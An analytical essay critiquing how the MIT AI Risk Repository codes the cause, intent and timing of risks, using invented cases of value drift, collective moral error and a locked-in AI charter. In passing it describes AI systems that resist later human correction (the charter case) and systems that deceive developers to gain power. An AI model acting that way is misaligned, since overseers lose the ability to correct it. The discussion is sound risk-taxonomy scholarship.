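A common counterfactual test of causation is whether the effect would have happened without the supposed cause. Courts use a version of it when they ask whether an injury would have occurred "but for" the defendant's act. If the advice has no influence on users, their standards stay at 80 and the assistant settles at 79. If the advice does influence users but the company stops retraining after the first round, users' standards approach 79 and stop there. Removing the influence in either direction cuts the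 loss from 45 points to at most one.

Both influences therefore pass the test, and neither could have produced the drift alone. The 45 points cannot be divided into a share due to the users and a share due to the assistants, any more than a rectangle's area can be divided between its width and its length.

The fake-news campaign in the first section was easier to code because the causation ran in one direction. The campaigners decided to deceive voters, and the model then wrote what they asked for. Nothing the model had done to them influenced that decision. In the assistants case, users' approval is partly an effect of earlier advice, which was itself an effect of still earlier approval.

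This loop arguably also started with people, since users slightly preferred easy advice before the assistants existed and the companies decided to train on approval. Without that preference, the drift would never have begun. But in the example, the original preference accounts for a gap of only one point between users and assistant. Repeated influence in both directions turned this into a loss of 45 points, so a code that records only the starting point leaves out most of what went wrong.

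### The problem of many hands

Users as a group and companies as a group both pass the counterfactual test, but perhaps no single user or company does. If one user out of ten million had ignored the assistants, the drift would have been the same. If one company had stopped training on approval, many of its customers might have moved to a competitor that still trained on it.

When many people each contribute a little to a harm, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the whole, which ethicists call the problem of many hands. The Human code doesn't capture this problem because it covers both a single campaigner who plans a deception and ten million users who each preferred a slightly easier answer. It also doesn't separate users from the companies that trained the product.

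Slattery and colleagues come closest to the problem in describing two subdomains. Under governance failure (6.5), they explain that the law usually assumes human actors with identifiable intentions, while an AI system's decisions can be too opaque for anyone to tell who is responsible for the result. Under lack of transparency (7.4), they mention a "responsibility gap" that may arise when auditors cannot assess whether a system complies with the rules.

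Both descriptions concern missing information, but in the assistants case, an investigator with every training record and conversation could fully explain the drift and still find nobody who had done more than a small part of it. This is a bigger problem for assigning blame than for preventing the harm, because a law against training on approval could stop all the companies at once.

### Evidence for a loop between users and models

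*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of loop with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations. It hypothesizes that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn them again, until a population becomes confident of something false.

The mathematical model has one AI adviser and $N-1$ people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps taking imperfect measurements of it, and anyone who relied only on their own measurements would eventually get the right answer. But people also share their beliefs with the AI, which combines them and sends back the result. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own.

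People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns this overconfidence and passes it on to everyone else.

Suppose the AI starts with a certain amount of confidence, $c$. Each person adds $\lambda_2 c$ to their own confidence. The AI then collects this from $N-1$ people and gives each a weight of $\lambda_1$, so it gets back $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 c$. What matters is whether this is more or less than it started with, and the threshold is

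$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1.$$

Above the threshold, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from new measurements grows only steadily, so early errors become permanent. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then fails to converge on the truth with probability 1, whereas at or below the threshold it does converge. They also ran 15 simulations at each of several settings. At 0.9 the group's beliefs moved towards the truth, and at 1.1 every run settled on a false value.

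The formula gives the same answer as the counterfactual test. With 100 people, $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.2$, the product is 2 and the group locks in an error. Reducing either people's trust in the AI or the weight the AI gives their beliefs to a quarter of its original value lowers the product to 0.5, and the group finds the truth. The two kinds of trust play the same role in the formula, so a coder can't use it to determine which is the main cause.

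It is less clear how often real groups would cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues call the condition fairly weak, because with 100 people both weights need only exceed 0.1. They also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI averaged its users, giving each a weight of $1/(N-1)$, the product would equal $\lambda_2$. Lock-in would then require the much stronger condition that people trust the AI more than themselves.

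The model also differs from the assistants case because it concerns a number with a true value, and the error begins by chance. With assistants, values move in a particular direction because users like easy advice. The model is good evidence about how loops behave, but it doesn't predict which way people's values will go.

The simulation comes closer to questions of value. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that read everyone's opinions and sent back a summary, which the simulated people took for expertise. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In a debate about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. This shows that a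 loop can produce extreme agreement from a balanced start. But a language model played all the people and was told how much to trust the authority, so real people might well behave differently.

To study real conversations, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts in these conversations, selected the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how diverse the concepts in users' messages were. If the loop exists, diversity should fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

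The diversity of value-related concepts fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes for which there were data. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, diversity fell on all six measures after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

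Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its newer training data, so a change at that moment may not be due to the feedback loop. Diversity is also a poor measure of drift, because people would disagree as much as before if everyone's standards slipped by the same amount. The study gives good reasons to take feedback loops seriously, but only weak evidence that they are already changing what people value.

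### The settled-question case and the charter case

The settled-question case looks easier to code. A document would probably say that experts and governments adopted a mistaken view about possible future people, and the coder would choose Human. The counterfactual test supports that choice, because the experts would have made the same mistake without AI advisers.

The mistake might not have lasted as long without the AI advisers, however, because people take the advisers' agreement with the experts as independent evidence. This is the double counting in the model by Qiu and colleagues. People started the error, but people and AI systems together sustain it. Entity has only one code to cover both how the error began and why it lasts, so documents that focus on different stages could receive different codes. Human is still the best code for the whole case, but it leaves out the AI advisers'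 contribution, which is the main reason to call this an AI risk.

The Human code fits the charter case better. The coalition chose the values and trained them into the systems before the systems did anything, so the causes form a chain rather than a loop. The lock-in still depends on the AI systems' resistance, since a later generation could otherwise correct the mistake. A document that began with this later generation might describe AI systems refusing to let people change their values, and the coder would choose AI. But a document that covered the whole sequence would almost certainly present the coalition's decision as the main cause.

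### Three definitions of "Other"

The natural code for a loop seems to be Other, but the repository's published materials define that code in three ways. On its website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative defines it as "Due to some other reason or ambiguous", which is close to the 2024 wording. In the main table of the 2026 paper, Slattery and colleagues apply it to a risk that "arises from human-AI interaction rather than either agent alone", or whose cause is ambiguous or unspecified. In the paper's supplementary note, they apply it when the main entity "is not a human or AI or is ambiguous".

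The definitions overlap, but they do not cover the same situations:

| What the source document says | Website | Main table (2026) | Supplementary note (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and AI systems produce the harm together | Fits "some other reason" | Named explicitly | Not named |
| Either people or AI systems might cause it | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| Something else causes it, such as an earthquake | Fits "some other reason" | No clear place | Named explicitly |
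| Nothing about the cause | Probably ambiguous | Named explicitly | Probably ambiguous |

These differences may not change many codes in practice. A document about a loop should get this code under all three definitions because it fits two levels at once. A document about an earthquake would also get this code, because the team has dropped its "environmental" code and no other code fits.

About a fifth of the coded risks have the code Other. This code can mean that people and AI systems interact, but it also covers documents that name no cause, leave two possibilities open or blame something else entirely. The team also coded its first several hundred risks under the 2024 definition, which does not mention interaction. The code alone doesn't show which of these situations applies, so a user who has seen only the main table could reasonably misread Other as a sign of interaction.

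### How well the authors' defence works

Slattery and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They explain that the Causal Taxonomy describes how existing lists attribute risks, and acknowledge that many risks come from interactions between people and AI systems. They call the division into human and AI sources a simplification, and add that the documents they reviewed rarely explained such interactions explicitly.

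This is a good answer to the complaint that the codes are false. If a document blames the assistants for the drift, AI is the correct code for that document. A separate code for interactions might also have had very few entries if few sources describe them.

The defence doesn't work for a document that does describe a loop. The paper by Qiu and colleagues probably wouldn't qualify for the repository because it covers a single kind of risk, but a general list of AI risks could easily include a paragraph summarising it. The coder would then have a clear explanation of how users and models influence each other, but could only code it as Other. The information would be lost because of the coding scheme rather than a vague source.

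The AI Risk Repository also suggests that regulators could use its codes to choose remedies, with training requirements for risks attributed to human decisions and technical standards for risks attributed to AI systems. This assumes that the attributions are a reasonable guide to where a regulator should intervene. In the assistants case, the codes would lead a regulator to a different remedy depending on which document she had read, even though weakening the influence in either direction could stop the drift.

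Restoring the old "both" code would solve part of the problem by separating joint causes from unknown ones. The team illustrated the code with an AI that people program to seek independence and that then starts improving itself. In that example, a human decision leads to an AI system's actions. The same code would also cover a loop in which users and assistants keep changing each other, so anyone using the database would have to read the quotation stored with each entry to tell the two apart.

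## Intent: expected and unexpected outcomes

After choosing an entity, the coder decides whether the risk was intentional, meaning that it came from an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The rule doesn't mention malice, blame or harm, so coders can apply it to a careless programmer as easily as to a fraudster. The three test cases are harder to code because the people in them pursue goals they think are good and largely get what they want. As with Entity, the codes for these cases come from applying the published rules, not from the MIT team.

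### What the definition leaves open

The definition doesn't specify whose goal counts. If an AI system deceives its developers to gain power, the outcome is what the system was pursuing and the opposite of what the developers wanted. Slattery and colleagues write only of "an entity pursuing a goal", but their coding suggests they mean the entity that caused the risk. In subdomain 7.1, which covers AI systems whose goals conflict with those of people, 51% of entries have the codes AI and Intentional. Few developers would expect their own systems to turn against them, so the coders were probably judging intent by the systems' goals.

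This convention is less helpful when the entity is Human, because that code covers users, companies and governments, who may want and expect different things. The definition also has no threshold for how likely a harm must seem to count as "expected", so coders have no rule for whether a harm qualifies when the company releasing a product might consider it certain, likely or barely possible.

The definition also doesn't include a date for judging whether an outcome is expected. An outcome that surprises everyone at first may be common knowledge ten years later, while the same companies are still producing it.

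It is also unclear whether people have to expect the harm or only the event that turns out to be harmful, because the published wordings differ. In the main table of the 2026 paper, a risk is Intentional if it occurs "due to an expected outcome", so people apparently only have to expect whatever gave rise to the risk. In the supplementary note, the risk itself has to be the expected outcome. Since the team defines a risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence, this might mean that people have to expect something unfortunate.

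### Intended and merely foreseen effects

A doctor who prescribes chemotherapy expects the patient to lose her hair, but he isn't trying to cause this. Philosophers disagree about whether such foreseen side effects are intentional.

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man pumping water into a house's supply after someone has poisoned the water. If he pumps to kill the people inside, he is poisoning them intentionally. If he knows about the poison but is only doing his usual job for his usual pay, then by her criteria he still pumps intentionally, but he doesn't intentionally supply poisoned water, because the poison plays no part in his reasons for pumping. This doesn't make him innocent, since he could have stopped.

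In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham instead called a consequence "obliquely" intentional if a person foresees it without wanting it. The repository's word "expected" also covers such consequences, since the man at the pump expects the household to drink the poison.

The MIT team may not have chosen this position deliberately. Its starting version grouped "side effects" with mistakes under Unintentional, but the current definitions don't mention side effects. Taken literally, the new wording moves every foreseen side effect to Intentional. However, the supplementary note still describes Unintentional risks as "unintended consequences", a phrase many people use both for surprises and for harms everyone knew about.

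The entries on environmental harm (6.6) suggest that the older idea survived in practice. Companies know their data centres use a lot of electricity and water, so under the literal rule much of the resulting damage would be coded Intentional. Only 10% of these entries have that code, while 67% are Unintentional. This may be because the coders reasoned that nobody aims to produce emissions, or because many of the source documents described the damage as a surprise, but the percentages alone don't show which.

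### The settled-question case

The governments in the settled-question case, who give possible future people almost no moral weight, know that spending little on preventing human extinction makes extinction slightly more likely. They think the other things the money can buy justify the added risk.

If the relevant outcome is the event, the code is Intentional. The governments were pursuing the goal of spending public money well, and they expected the increase in risk. The definition does not require them to have wanted the increase or meant any harm.

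If the relevant outcome is the harm, the code is Unintentional. The governments expected the harm to be small and acceptable, but they were doing something terribly wrong. They would have stopped if anyone had convinced them of this. The supplementary note supports this reading because it makes the risk itself the expected outcome and because it refers to unintended consequences.

The disagreement arises because the governments are mistaken about a value, not a fact. Suppose a cook puts arsenic in a guest's tea, thinking it is sugar. She doesn't expect his death, so the rule correctly codes it as Unintentional. Now suppose a lord starves a rebellious village because he sincerely believes its inhabitants deserve it. He knows exactly what will happen to them. His only mistake is thinking that this is just, and more information about the effects of hunger wouldn't correct that mistake. The settled-question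 case resembles the lord's in this respect.

Another of Anscombe's examples helps explain why the rule gives no clear answer here. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank belongs to Smith. His act is then intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under the description "sawing Smith's plank." In the same way, the governments knowingly made extinction more likely but did not knowingly wrong future generations. The definition of Intent doesn't specify which description the coder should use.

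The comparison is imperfect because the man could find out who owns the plank by asking Smith, whereas the governments already have all the facts and would need a better moral argument. But this makes the governments' case harder to code under the rule, because "expected" refers to foresight and they foresaw the outcome very well.

Sociologists who study unexpected outcomes have mostly been interested in failures of foresight too. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) summarises the sources of such outcomes that Robert Merton identified in 1936. They include ignorance, error and the "immediacy of basic values". Merton used the last term to mean that people can be so committed to a value that they don't consider the consequences of acting on it. This doesn't describe the governments in the settled-question case, which considered the consequences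 carefully.

### Can the coder choose between the readings?

A good reason to reject the harm reading is that many people who do terrible things believe they are right. A terrorist who uses an AI system to plan a massacre may consider it a sacred duty. If a risk is Intentional only when people expect to do wrong, his attack would be coded as Unintentional, the same as a software bug, which no security official would want.

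Defenders of the harm reading could reply that people need only expect to hurt somebody, whether or not they think the harm is just. The terrorist expects deaths, so his attack would again be Intentional. But this doesn't settle the case of the governments, because philosophers disagree about whether anyone is harmed when possible people never come to exist, as nobody is there to suffer the loss. To apply the revised rule, the coder would have to take a position on a question very close to the one the society got wrong. The as-presented rule is meant to spare coders such judgements.

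The event reading is closer to the wording of the definition and easier to apply, so it is probably the better choice. But it gives conscientious officials who weighed every consequence the same code as people who set out to do damage.

Some coders might choose Other instead, because the team uses it for risks that fit several levels of a dimension. However, the team defines Other as the level for sources that leave the intentionality unclear. Its example is a sentence about AI systems infringing privacy, which could happen on purpose or by accident. A good document about the settled-question case would explain exactly what everyone expected and why. The event it describes could fit either level, depending on how the coder understands the levels. Coding it as Other would make it indistinguishable from documents that never discuss intent, and Other already covers 30% of the coded risks.

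The coding rules allow more than one code for the same risk and give no way to choose between them, so better documents would not remove the ambiguity. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users can classify new risks consistently, so nobody knows how often such disagreements would arise.

The coder may not be able to decide by asking whether the society deserves blame, because philosophers disagree about that too. Gideon Rosen argues in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that an ancient slaveholder who never had reason to doubt slavery may not be to blame for owning slaves. On Rosen's view, moral ignorance excuses people much as factual ignorance does, unless they are to blame for being ignorant. Elizabeth Harman replies in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011) that sincerely believing an action to be right does not generally excuse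 a person for doing wrong. Neither code is a judgement about blame, but people who use the database may well read them that way. Intentional may then sound too harsh for the governments if Rosen is right, and Unintentional may sound too kind if Harman is right.

### The charter case and malicious design

The charter case is easier to code, most naturally as Human, Intentional, Pre-deployment, because the coalition deliberately built its values into the AI systems before release and wanted them to last. The governments in the settled-question case, by contrast, only accepted a higher risk of extinction.

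This is also the code for deliberately malicious design. It covers most of what Yampolskiy discusses under Path A, the dangers that people create on purpose before deployment. His examples include computer viruses, robots built to kill, and sabotage by anyone with access to an unfinished system, including a janitor. Only about 2% of the risks in the MIT database combine these three levels. Someone searching for this combination to find examples of sabotage would also find the charter case, and its causal codes would not show that the charter's authors consulted widely and meant well.

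Unlike the settled-question case, the charter case is mainly a problem of misclassification. The rules give a fairly definite code, but that code hides what matters about the risk. The coalition's intent is important because it explains why the values are so hard to remove, but the values are dangerous because they are mistaken, a mistake nobody intended.

Yampolskiy put the nearest equivalent under Path C, which covers mistakes made before deployment and includes systems that work as intended but that other people reject. His example is an AI system that the Islamic State correctly builds to enforce sharia law, which people in the West might consider malevolent. He adds that people in the Islamic State might say the same of a Western system that enforced liberal democracy. The MIT team coded Path C as Unintentional when it adapted his grid. The charter case would therefore probably have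 been Unintentional under the scheme from which the Causal Taxonomy developed, although the current definition points to Intentional.

Yampolskiy's example differs slightly from the charter case. His communities disagree, and he doesn't decide which of them is right, whereas the charter case stipulates that the coalition is wrong about animals. He also considered the problem of correction. Another design mistake he lists is failing to make a system cooperate with the people who maintain it, which matters most if they later discover an error in the original design. The coalition creates this problem on purpose, to protect against tyrants.

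Slattery and colleagues could point out that the Domain Taxonomy can separate the cases. A weapon or a virus would normally go into domain 4, on malicious actors and misuse, and the coalition contains no malicious actors. This is a fair defence for anyone who uses both taxonomies, but it doesn't help someone who uses only the Causal Taxonomy to find out how AI risks arise.

### When the goals themselves change

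The assistants case looks like the easiest of the three to code. No one expected the assistants' advice to weaken people's sense of duty, so a document that described the case this way would count as Unintentional on either reading of the definition.

But suppose that in the tenth year a researcher publishes an accurate forecast of the drift, and the companies read it and carry on as before. From then on, the drift is a foreseen side effect, which counts as Intentional under the literal rule, even though the product, the companies and the harm haven't changed. In a document about the whole period, the outcome would be unexpected for the first decade and expected for the next two, so the coder would probably have to choose Other.

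The forecast might also change what happens. Merton lists public predictions among the sources of unexpected outcomes, because people can make a prediction false by reacting to it. Customers might demand stricter assistants, or they might conclude that the decline is normal and stop worrying.

The larger difficulty is that people judge outcomes by their goals, and in this case the goals change along with the outcomes. In the invented survey from the discussion of feedback loops, the population's standards fall steadily from 80 to 35 over thirty years. How bad the final result looks depends on when the people judging it formed their standards:

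| Whose standards | Their score | How far the society of year 30 falls short |
|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 80 | 45 points |
| People in year 10 | 65 | 30 points |
| People in year 20 | 50 | 15 points |
| People in year 30 | 35 | 0 points |

An observer in year 30 who judges by her own standards sees nothing wrong. Her neighbours behave as she thinks they should, and her assistant's advice seems sensible to her. If she reads about the early years, she may even pity people who spent their weekends visiting relatives they found tiresome. A thermostat whose target followed the room's temperature would fail in a similar way, because it would never switch on the heating, however cold the room became.

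If this observer wrote a general list of AI risks, she would leave out the drift because she doesn't think anything unfortunate has occurred. The team collects descriptions of unfortunate occurrences, so the drift would never reach a coder and couldn't be given the wrong code for Intent. By stipulation, she would reject the change if she carefully compared the old and new values. But she hasn't made that comparison, and under the as-presented rule a coder can't make it for her.

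The team could consistently judge intent by what people expected when the product first came into use. The assistants case would then always be Unintentional, if there were a document to code. But this coding would not show whether the change was bad. The first users of a new technology can rarely foresee how it will affect morality, so real moral progress would also count as an unexpected outcome.

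### Is it enough to separate misuse from accident?

The MIT team might reply that Intent is a simple code that only needs to separate misuse, in which somebody uses AI to do damage, from accidents, in which something goes wrong. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* page supports this view by describing domain 4 as "intentional misuse of AI systems by bad actors", and between 82% and 89% of the entries in each of that domain's subdomains are coded Intentional. The code works well for these risks, and a finer scheme would take longer to apply and would probably produce more disagreements.

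However, the team doesn't keep to this simpler purpose when coding the database. Many of the Intentional entries are about AI systems in subdomain 7.1 that pursue their own goals, and most of these describe neither a person misusing a system nor an ordinary accident. The team evidently finds it useful to record that an outcome served somebody's or something's goal, even without misuse.

The test cases also fall between misuse and accident, as do many of the harms that some researchers call structural risks. Intent combines at least three questions, and they can have different answers:

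| Risk | Did they expect it? | Did they aim at it? | Did they see it as a harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster steals savings with a cloned voice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A company's data centre adds to emissions | Yes | No | Yes |
| A coalition makes its charter's values permanent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Governments accept a higher risk of extinction | Yes | No | No |
| Incomplete training data make a system biased | No | No | No |

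The definition includes only the question about expectation. A reader who sees the code Intentional may well assume that the answer to all three questions is yes, as it is for the fraudster and for most of the examples in domain 4. This assumption is most misleading in the charter case, where the missing answer explains the failure.

The usual remedies for misuse and accidents would not work in the charter case either. Yampolskiy thinks very little can be done about AI systems made malevolent on purpose until making them is a crime. Such a law would not apply to the coalition, whose members wanted to protect the public. Safety engineers testing the finished systems for accidents would compare their behaviour with the charter and find that the systems followed it exactly.

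## Timing: before and after deployment

The last causal code, Timing, records when, relative to deployment, the source document presents the risk as occurring. Yampolskiy did not define deployment, and the MIT team takes it to mean use by end users, not just developers. A model that engineers have tested every day for a year is still pre-deployment if nobody else uses it. The codes for the test cases again come from applying the published rules, not from the MIT team.

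This works well for a product that a company builds, releases and then leaves alone, as long as it is clear what "occurring" means.

### When does a risk occur?

Yampolskiy asked at which stage a system acquired its undesirable properties. Slattery and colleagues ask when the risk occurs, which could mean when something goes wrong or when it harms someone. Their example of a Pre-deployment risk is a vulnerability caused by a programming error. This dates the risk by its cause, since attackers would normally exploit the vulnerability after release. They also attribute much unfair discrimination (1.1) to human choices about programming and training data, most of which are made before release. Yet only 16% of the entries in that subdomain are coded as Pre-deployment, while 61% are coded as Post-deployment. In many of these entries, the source documents or the coders seem to have dated the risk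 by its harm.

Yampolskiy's grid has the same problem. He lists bugs and misaligned goals as mistakes made before deployment, then again as mistakes after deployment if nobody has found them. *Astra* (2026), a risk assessment scheme with the same three causal factors, avoids this by recording the stage at which a risk originates.

The timing code would be nearly useless if every risk were coded by when its harm occurs, because almost all of them would be Post-deployment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents involving AI, uses the MIT categories. Of its 988 classified incidents, 97% (958) are Post-deployment, compared with 62% of the risks in the MIT repository. A program assigned the incident codes, so the exact figures may be off, but it is not surprising that most harm from AI systems occurs once people are using them.

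### Four dates in one code

Cause and harm are only two of the dates that matter. A full account of a risk would give four:

1. when the cause begins
2. when the harm begins
3. when people could first notice that something is wrong
4. when it is too late to reverse the harm

The four dates in the fake-news campaign from the first section probably fall within a few weeks of each other, after the model's release and before the election result is final, so a single timing code loses little information.

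In slow value drift and collective philosophical error, the dates can be decades apart, and their order matters as much as the gaps between them. People can correct a mistake only between the time they could notice it and the time it becomes irreversible, so they have no chance to correct it if it becomes irreversible first. In the simulation by Qiu and colleagues, opinions became less diverse before they locked in, so an observer could have had some warning.

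The timelines below use invented dates. In each case, year 0 is when the AI systems first come into use.

| Date | The assistants case | The settled-question case | The charter case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause begins | Year 0, when companies first retrain on users' approval | Year −12, when experts agree on the wrong answer | Year −2, when the coalition trains its values into the systems |
| Harm begins | Year 0, very slightly | Year −9, when governments cut spending on preventing extinction | Year 0, when the systems start to run public services |
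| People could notice | Year 3, if somebody repeats the same survey | No fixed date, because people need a better argument rather than new facts | Year 40, when a new argument about animals becomes known |
| Too late to reverse | No fixed date, but correction becomes harder as people who remember the old standards die | The date of an extinction, if one happens | Year 0, because the systems resist changes |

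The survey date is based on the earlier example, in which people's standards fall by 1.5 points a year. With a margin of error of three points, the survey would first clearly detect the fall in the third year. It would show that standards had changed, but not whether the change was for the worse.

### An error older than the AI systems

In the settled-question case, the experts make their mistake twelve years before any government uses an AI adviser. A coder who reads the definition literally would therefore choose Pre-deployment. The same code would apply to a bug that a programmer introduced the week before release and to a moral mistake inherited from ancient Rome.

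However, Slattery and colleagues describe Timing as a stage in the "AI lifecycle", and the experts' debate isn't part of any AI system's lifecycle. The error is connected to AI because the advisers later prolong it while governments are using them, which favours Post-deployment. A document that covers both the debate and the advice could also be coded as Other, because it describes events before and after deployment, and the rules don't specify which reading to use.

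Some evidence suggests that coders use Pre-deployment for faults in society as well as in systems. Governance failure (6.5) is the only subdomain where Pre-deployment is the most common timing, at 40% of entries. This may be because many documents describe weak laws that predate the AI systems, though the percentages don't show the reason.

Post-deployment is probably the best choice, because without the advisers this would hardly be an AI risk. But the best Entity code is Human, which refers to the experts and governments that started the error. Coders choose each code separately, so the codes can describe different moments. If the coder also chooses Intentional, the combination is Human, Intentional, Post-deployment, which suggests people deliberately doing something harmful with a finished AI system. This combination is the most common in the repository, at 18% of the coded risks, and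 also applies to the fake-news campaign.

### Ninety versions of the same assistant

The assistants case is difficult because it has more than one deployment. The companies release a new version every four months, 90 in all. While people use version 31, the companies collect their approval as training data for version 32. The same four months are therefore post-deployment for version 31 and pre-deployment for version 32.

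Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their Timing categories simplify reality, because developers often deploy, monitor, retrain and update models in continuous cycles. But they don't explain how to code a risk that develops over many cycles.

The timing code depends on whether the coder considers the deployment of the product or of each model, and the published definitions support both readings. The team's definition of deployment refers to a "product", and people have used this product since year 0, so all the later retraining is Post-deployment. The definition of the Post-deployment level refers to "the AI model", and each version is arguably a new model. On that reading, the drift occurs both before and after deployment, so its code is Other. A coder could even choose Pre-deployment for a document that mentions only how the company trained one version.

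Yampolskiy noticed a similar problem with self-improving AI systems. He called the difference between the two phases "very blurry" and suggested dividing such a system's history at the point where it reaches at least human-level intelligence. This wouldn't help with the assistants, which could cause the same drift without becoming more intelligent.

How drift is coded could affect whether a company addresses it. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations concerned about safety during development may find the Pre-deployment risks, 13% of the total, particularly relevant. A company that looked only at those risks would miss an entry about drift coded as Post-deployment, even though it could most easily stop the drift during development, by no longer training on approval.

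Testing each version before release might not reveal the drift either. In the earlier example, each version gives advice half a point laxer than the version before. If the company compares each version only with its predecessor and allows a difference of one point, every version passes, even though the advice becomes more than 44 points laxer in total. To detect the drift, the company would have to compare each version with a fixed standard from year 0.

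### The charter case

The charter case has the clearest timing. The coalition builds its mistake into the systems before release, so the natural code is Pre-deployment. This code is useful because it identifies the only period when the mistake would have been easy to correct.

But the code does not show that the mistake becomes irreversible forty years before people could notice it. An ordinary bug that a company finds and fixes within a week of release can get the same code. This is misclassification, as with Intent.

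A document that started with the later generation's attempts to change the systems would be coded as Post-deployment. A document that gave equal weight to those attempts and the systems' design would be coded as Other.

### "Both" and "not specified"

The code "Other" poorly describes a risk that clearly occurs both before and after deployment, because it also covers documents that never mention timing. The team coded these two cases separately until it reduced each dimension to three levels.

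The published definitions of Other also differ. The main table of the 2026 paper mentions risks that occur in both phases and risks without a specified time, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative website mentions only risks without a specified time. A reader who relied on the website could see a detailed account of drift across 90 versions coded as Other and wrongly conclude that it didn't specify when the drift occurred.

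The merged code also weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Other is the most common timing for competitive dynamics (6.4), at 55%, and for AI systems that pursue their own goals (7.1), at 48%. Slattery and colleagues infer from such figures that these risks may arise several times during development and deployment. That may well be true, but the figures would be the same if most of the documents didn't mention when the risks arise. The same ambiguity affects the quarter of all coded risks that have this timing.

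### Why speed and duration are missing

Timing places a risk before or after deployment, so it can't record how fast the risk develops or how long it lasts. A trading system that crashes a market in ten minutes and an assistant that weakens people's sense of duty over thirty years can both be coded as Post-deployment. Coders have no field for duration, even when a document states it.

This limit probably comes from Yampolskiy's original question. Someone who asks when a machine became dangerous is looking for a turning point, and the speed of the change matters less. Slattery and colleagues list likelihood, severity and interactions between risks among the things they could not capture, but do not mention speed or duration.

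In the assistants case, the speed of the change is part of the explanation. If people's standards fell by 45 points in a year, parents would notice that their adult children had stopped visiting, and newspapers would write about it. The same fall over thirty years might never seem like news, because each year would look much like the last. One could reasonably object that few lists of AI risks give a speed and that another field would mean more work for the coders. Some other coding schemes do record whether a harm builds up gradually.

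### The combined causal codes

The three causal codes allow 27 combinations. For each test case, the table lists the combinations that a careful coder could defend for an accurate document. Documents about the same case may receive different codes because they describe different parts of it, but the table counts a result as ambiguous only if the same document could receive more than one code.

The table omits Other under Intent because it assumes the documents explain what people expected. If the companies in the assistants case received a forecast of the drift and ignored it, more combinations would be possible. For the charter case, the table lists only Intentional, the code that the current definition of Intent points to.

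Thirteen of the 27 combinations of causal codes are defensible for at least one case. Seven are defensible for the assistants case, and five of those are also defensible for the settled-question case. A user therefore often couldn't tell slow value drift from collective philosophical error by the causal codes alone.

| Case | Entity | Intent | Timing | Number | Ambiguity | Misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
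| Assistants | Human | Unintentional | Pre-deployment, Post-deployment or Other | 3 | Timing | Entity hides the influence of the advice |
| Assistants | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment or Other | 2 | Timing | Entity hides the users' influence on the assistants |
| Assistants | Other | Unintentional | Post-deployment or Other | 2 | Timing | Entity hides the feedback loop |
| Settled-question | Human | Intentional or Unintentional | Pre-deployment, Post-deployment or Other | 6 | Intent and Timing | Entity hides the AI advisers' contribution |
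| Settled-question | Other | Intentional or Unintentional | Post-deployment or Other | 4 | Intent and Timing | Entity hides that people started the error |
| Charter | Human | Intentional | Pre-deployment, Post-deployment or Other | 3 | None | Intent hides the mistake, and Timing hides that it is irreversible before anyone notices |
| Charter | AI | Intentional | Post-deployment | 1 | None | Entity hides the coalition's decision |

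## The subdomains for lost agency and a degraded information ecosystem

Slow value drift and collective philosophical error often receive the same combination of causal codes, so telling them apart depends on the Domain Taxonomy. Judging by their names, loss of human agency and autonomy (5.2) seems to fit drift, and pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality (3.2) seems to fit collective error. The codes for the test cases again come from applying the published descriptions, not from the MIT team.

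### What counts as lost agency

Slattery and colleagues give each subdomain a short definition and a longer description based on the documents they reviewed. In the short definition of 5.2, either people delegate "key decisions" to AI systems, or AI systems make decisions that reduce people's control and autonomy. As a result, people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled". Because these results are only possible, a coder probably needs to find just one of the two causes.

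The longer description explains how this might happen. People who leave creative and analytical work to AI systems get less practice at thinking for themselves. Those who rely on AI for choices about meals, careers and relationships may lose their sense of free will. Organisations may hand over control to save money or keep up with competitors, which could leave many people jobless and helpless. Slattery and colleagues accept that delegation is often useful and worry only about delegation that is "unconstrained or inappropriate".

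The table applies the short definition to the three test cases.

| Part of the definition | Assistants case | Settled-question case | Charter case |
|---|---|---|---|
| People delegate key decisions | Doubtful, because they ask for advice and then decide | No, because governments decide | Yes, because the systems run public services |
| AI decisions reduce human control | No, because the assistants obey | No | Yes, because the systems resist changes |
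| People feel disempowered | No | No | Yes, once a later generation finds the mistake |
| People can't shape a fulfilling life | Depends on whose standards apply | Not obviously | Perhaps |
| People think less well | Not necessarily | No | No |

The assistants case fits the subdomain for lost agency less well than its subject suggests, because the problem is in what people value. Coding thirty years of following advice as a kind of delegation would describe only how they make decisions.

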